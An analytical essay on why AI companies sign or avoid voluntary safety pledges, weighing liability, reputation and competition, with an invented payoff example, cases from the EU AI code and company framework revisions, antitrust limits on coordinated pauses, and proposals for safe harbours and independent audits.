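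Federal AI bills had stalled before six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so on this model the companies had little reason to promise the government anything burdensome. But a company may also sign to improve its reputation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this effect is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that rivals almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This is his account of his own strategy, and he gives no figures, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff.

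Governments can also reward companies for joining. The US Environmental Protection Agency described one voluntary pollution programme as "enforcement neutral", meaning members would get no relief from normal scrutiny, but its later Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews (Innes and Sam, 2008).

### An example with invented numbers

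The basic model assumes that a company keeps the agreement it makes. To see what liability does, suppose a government asks an AI developer to promise outside testing of its next model. All the figures here are invented:

- Signing is worth $30 million to the developer: $20 million for averting a possible law and $10 million in reputation.
- The testing costs $12 million.
- If the developer signs and skips the testing, it has a 60% chance of having to pay a penalty.
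- If it signs and does the testing, it still has a 10% chance of having to pay, because a court may decide that the tests were too thin or came too late.

The 10% matters a lot. A promise to test a model leaves room for argument about what counts as a test, so even an honest company takes some risk by making it. The table shows the developer's average gain or loss from signing, compared with refusing.

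| Penalty | Sign and skip the testing | Sign and test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$30 million | +$18 million | Sign and skip |
| $10 million | +$24 million | +$17 million | Sign and skip |
| $100 million | −$30 million | +$8 million | Sign and test |
| $300 million | −$150 million | −$12 million | Refuse |

A penalty below $24 million is too small to make the developer keep its promise. Between $24 million and $180 million, the developer signs and does the testing. Above $180 million, it refuses to sign, even though it would have been willing to test. If an honest company faced no risk of being penalized, no penalty would be large enough to deter it from signing.

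Actual penalties can be lower or higher than that range. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. But a false statement in a prospectus about testing could cost a company billions. A company might therefore readily sign a commitment at the White House but refuse to repeat any of it to investors.

The example assumes that breaking the promise does no damage to the developer's reputation, and that one signature is enough to avert the law. In practice, a company can refuse to sign and hope that its rivals' signatures avert the law for everyone. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a collective target, and finds that some firms have an incentive to take part despite this free riding.

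### Refusing, or signing one chapter

The most direct response to legal risk is to refuse to sign. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). This seems to fit the bottom row of the table. By contrast, Meta has signed all three main government-brokered pledges, none of which has an enforcer.

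Kaplan also gave a commercial reason, arguing that the code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A company that dislikes a regulation has an interest in calling it legally uncertain, so his statement can't show how much fear of liability influenced Meta's refusal.

OpenAI called the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice a workable way to meet the European rules. Google also signed, but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Their decisions make sense because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, and signing can reduce their legal risk.

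xAI signed only part of the code. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes the company's complaint that other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach". The European Commission presents the transparency and copyright chapters as a way to demonstrate compliance with one article of the Act and the safety chapter as relevant to another, so xAI could accept the benefit of one chapter and find its own way to comply with the rest.

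xAI accepted the safety chapter, which overlaps most with the government-brokered pledges, but rejected the copyright chapter. If legal exposure explains this choice, xAI was more worried about its training data than about its safety promises.

### Softer verbs and familiar promises

A company that wants the credit for signing can ask for vaguer wording. In the invented example, suppose the promise to "test" becomes a promise to "prioritise testing". An enforcer would struggle to prove a breach, so the chance of a penalty might fall to 4% if the developer skips the tests and 1% if it does them. With a $300 million penalty, signing and skipping the tests now leaves the developer $18 million better off than refusing to sign, compared with $15 million if it signs and does them, so it signs again but does no testing.

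The pledges contain many such verbs, but soft wording has other causes too. Six companies have to agree on one text, and officials may not know enough to draft a precise promise. Earlier drafts with firmer verbs, and lawyers' comments on them, would be much better evidence that liability weakened the wording.

It is even safer for a company to promise what it already does, because keeping the promise requires almost no change. Rugaber and colleagues noticed promises of this kind in the Joint Commitment. Such a promise can still be useful if it stops a company from abandoning a good practice later. But it adds little when it is signed, so a government that counts signatures may overstate what it has obtained.

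Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is a counterexample. In September 2026, before the Joint Commitment, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving an outside team ongoing access like that of employees, so that the team could check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments and report incidents. By the end of November, the company had begun working with such evaluators. No statute required this, and an outsider with that much access is well placed to discover a broken promise, so reputation or conviction must sometimes outweigh the legal risk.

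### The right to revise

A company can also make a firm promise but keep the power to change it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The new version says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than an unlimited right to revise, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

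From 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. A promise gives outsiders little assurance if the company edits it just before it starts to apply, even when the edit is public and the reasons are sound.

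The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise, in place since 2023, to hold back models unless it could first put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and set out many of the company's plans as public goals on which it would report progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

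### Lawsuits or rivals?

Jared Kaplan's explanation was about competition, and the triggers in both companies' revision clauses are too. Not every retreat from a promise should be read as a reaction to legal risk.

Fear of lawsuits and fear of competition should lead companies to behave differently. A company worried about lawsuits can keep testing its models and stop talking about it, because only the promise exposes it to legal risk. Silence doesn't help a company worried about its rivals, because the testing itself takes time and money, so it has a reason to cut the testing and may do so openly. By this measure, Anthropic's change in February 2026 looks like a response to competition, because the company changed what it was prepared to do and published the change.

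An earlier decision by Anthropic looks more like a response to law. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the statute's requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so that policy could go beyond the law or differ from it. A company with two documents can put what it is certain to do in the binding one and its ambitions in the other. A court might still have to decide whether the voluntary policy counts as part of the framework, and false statements about either document could be illegal. But the separation probably reduces how many promises California can enforce.

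Competition would remain a problem even if all legal risk vanished. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition, signed by OpenAI researchers among others, whose supporters argued for slowing the race together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer to cooperate. When campaigners asked every lab in 2023 to pause large training runs for six months, none did. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

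### Evidence from other promises

Nobody appears to have measured whether liability makes AI pledges rarer or vaguer. Climate targets, privacy policies and financial forecasts offer some evidence, although none is a close match.

In 2022 South Pole, a consultancy that sells advice on climate strategy and how to communicate it, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 12 countries. Of those with science-based emissions targets, about a quarter did not plan to publicise them, which South Pole called "greenhushing". The survey did not establish why. Some of these companies may have feared lawsuits, but others may have wanted to avoid criticism from activists or conservative politicians.

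The cause is clearer in a Canadian case. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with adequate evidence, based on an internationally recognised method. Penalties could reach 3% of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, immediately removed everything from its website and social media, citing uncertainty about the law. In November 2025 the federal government proposed dropping parts of the rule because it thought they were discouraging environmental efforts. The episode shows that a new penalty can silence companies very quickly, though the public may not have lost much, since some of the deleted claims may have been misleading.

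Privacy policies show what happens when companies cannot stay silent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires companies to explain what they do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Thomas Linden and three colleagues (2020) compared 6,278 policies before and after it. The policies became considerably longer, covered more practices and on average became more specific. But many covered extra subjects only in vaguer terms. The results partly support both the prediction that enforcement leads to more disclosure and the prediction that it leads to evasive drafting.

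Studies of company forecasts are more relevant to promises about the future. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 shareholder lawsuits over disclosure and found that companies tended to provide less information after being sued. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied a 1995 law that reduced the risk of lawsuits by protecting American companies from some suits over forward-looking statements. Among 523 technology and pharmaceutical firms, more issued forecasts in the year after the law passed, and the increase was larger among firms with a higher risk of being sued.

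Together, these studies fit the invented example reasonably well. More liability tends to make companies say less when disclosure is voluntary, but they say more when the law requires it. The argument is then about how precise they have to be.

### When rivals promise to slow down together

AI companies could try to solve the competition problem by each promising to slow down if the others do. Such promises are highly suspect under American antitrust law.

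Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint pause in developing and releasing models could easily look like such an agreement.

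Felstead explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low because the companies have no agreement. If each signs a contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. The parts that make a pause credible, such as verification and consequences for cheating, are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

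Arguing that the pause prevents a catastrophe might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause over catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

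Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini have already sued the companies that make these products in federal court in California, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They sued six days after 12 September 2026, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation.

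The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself. Public support for a rival's proposal is stronger evidence, but it falls short of accepting terms. Amodei's essay also helps the defence, because he writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, which reads more like a request than a deal. But companies can reach an illegal agreement without a written contract, and the lawsuit may give the subscribers access to private messages.

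The Joint Commitment looks much safer under antitrust law, because a promise by each company to hire an auditor does not limit what anyone produces. The regular meetings on standards need more care, because a discussion about when a model is safe to release can turn into one about release dates. Antitrust law may also help explain why the Seoul text lets each company set its own risk thresholds, although the text does not give that reason. A shared threshold would make the promise to withhold a dangerous model harder to evade, but it would also bring the promise closer to a joint limit on output.

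Companies can still face antitrust enforcement over an agreement that the government brokered. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices argued that federal officials knew and approved of their buying programmes. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised it. A president's signature on a voluntary accord would be a similarly weak defence for an agreement to restrict output.

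### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. Senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

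The administration also disliked the idea of an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal view, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking barriers to new competitors (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

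The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. The Justice Department and the FTC were already updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

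Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks existing routes allow more joint safety work than the waiver debate implies (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This seems right for sharing test methods or incident reports. It is much less certain for an agreement to delay models, and a Justice Department letter would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

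### Getting firmer promises

Three other proposals would change what companies have to gain or lose by making a precise promise.

A safe harbour for honest disclosure would protect a company that tried to keep its promise, fell short and promptly said so. In the invented example, suppose this cut the honest developer's chance of a $300 million penalty from 10% to 5%. Signing and testing would then leave it $3 million better off than refusing. The 1995 law on forecasts suggests that companies respond to such protection. It would be hard to exclude a company that never intended to test and confesses the day before a newspaper exposes it. A reasonable rule would require the company to disclose the failure before anyone else discovered it and to provide records of what it had tried to do. The rule should also leave injured people free to claim compensation.

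Lawmakers could instead impose the same duty on every large developer. A company would no longer gain anything by refusing to sign, and a cautious developer would not fall behind rivals that spent less. The antitrust problem would also mostly disappear, since, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei now proposes legislation on five subjects, including risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. He, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Altman disagree about who should enforce such rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, while Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory. Altman favours an international forum led by the United States.

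Ferguson's objection applies here too, since an established company can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can. California partly addressed it by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest developers. A bigger drawback is that a universal duty has to pass the legislature and may be weakened in the process. SB 53's compulsory audit, for example, was removed before the bill passed. A law that requires little of every company may achieve less than a pledge that a few companies take seriously.

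Outside audits reduce uncertainty about whether a company kept its commitments. Suppose the developer in the example pays $3 million for an audit against a clear standard, which reduces its chance of a mistaken penalty from 10% to 2%. It would then gain $9 million by signing and testing, even with a $300 million penalty. A developer that skipped the tests would also be more likely to get caught. These benefits depend on the auditor being willing to report findings the company doesn't like.

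Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied that problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to have private auditors measure their pollution but chose and paid the auditors themselves. The researchers worked with the state regulator on a trial covering 473 plants. For a randomly selected group, the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and their plants cut pollution.

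Judging whether an AI developer's controls are "robust" is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so auditors of AI companies would also need an agreed standard. But the Joint Commitment has the same weakness that the experiment corrected, because each company hires its own auditor and the text doesn't provide for anyone to check the auditor's work. The signatories could fix much of this without legislation by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the auditors.
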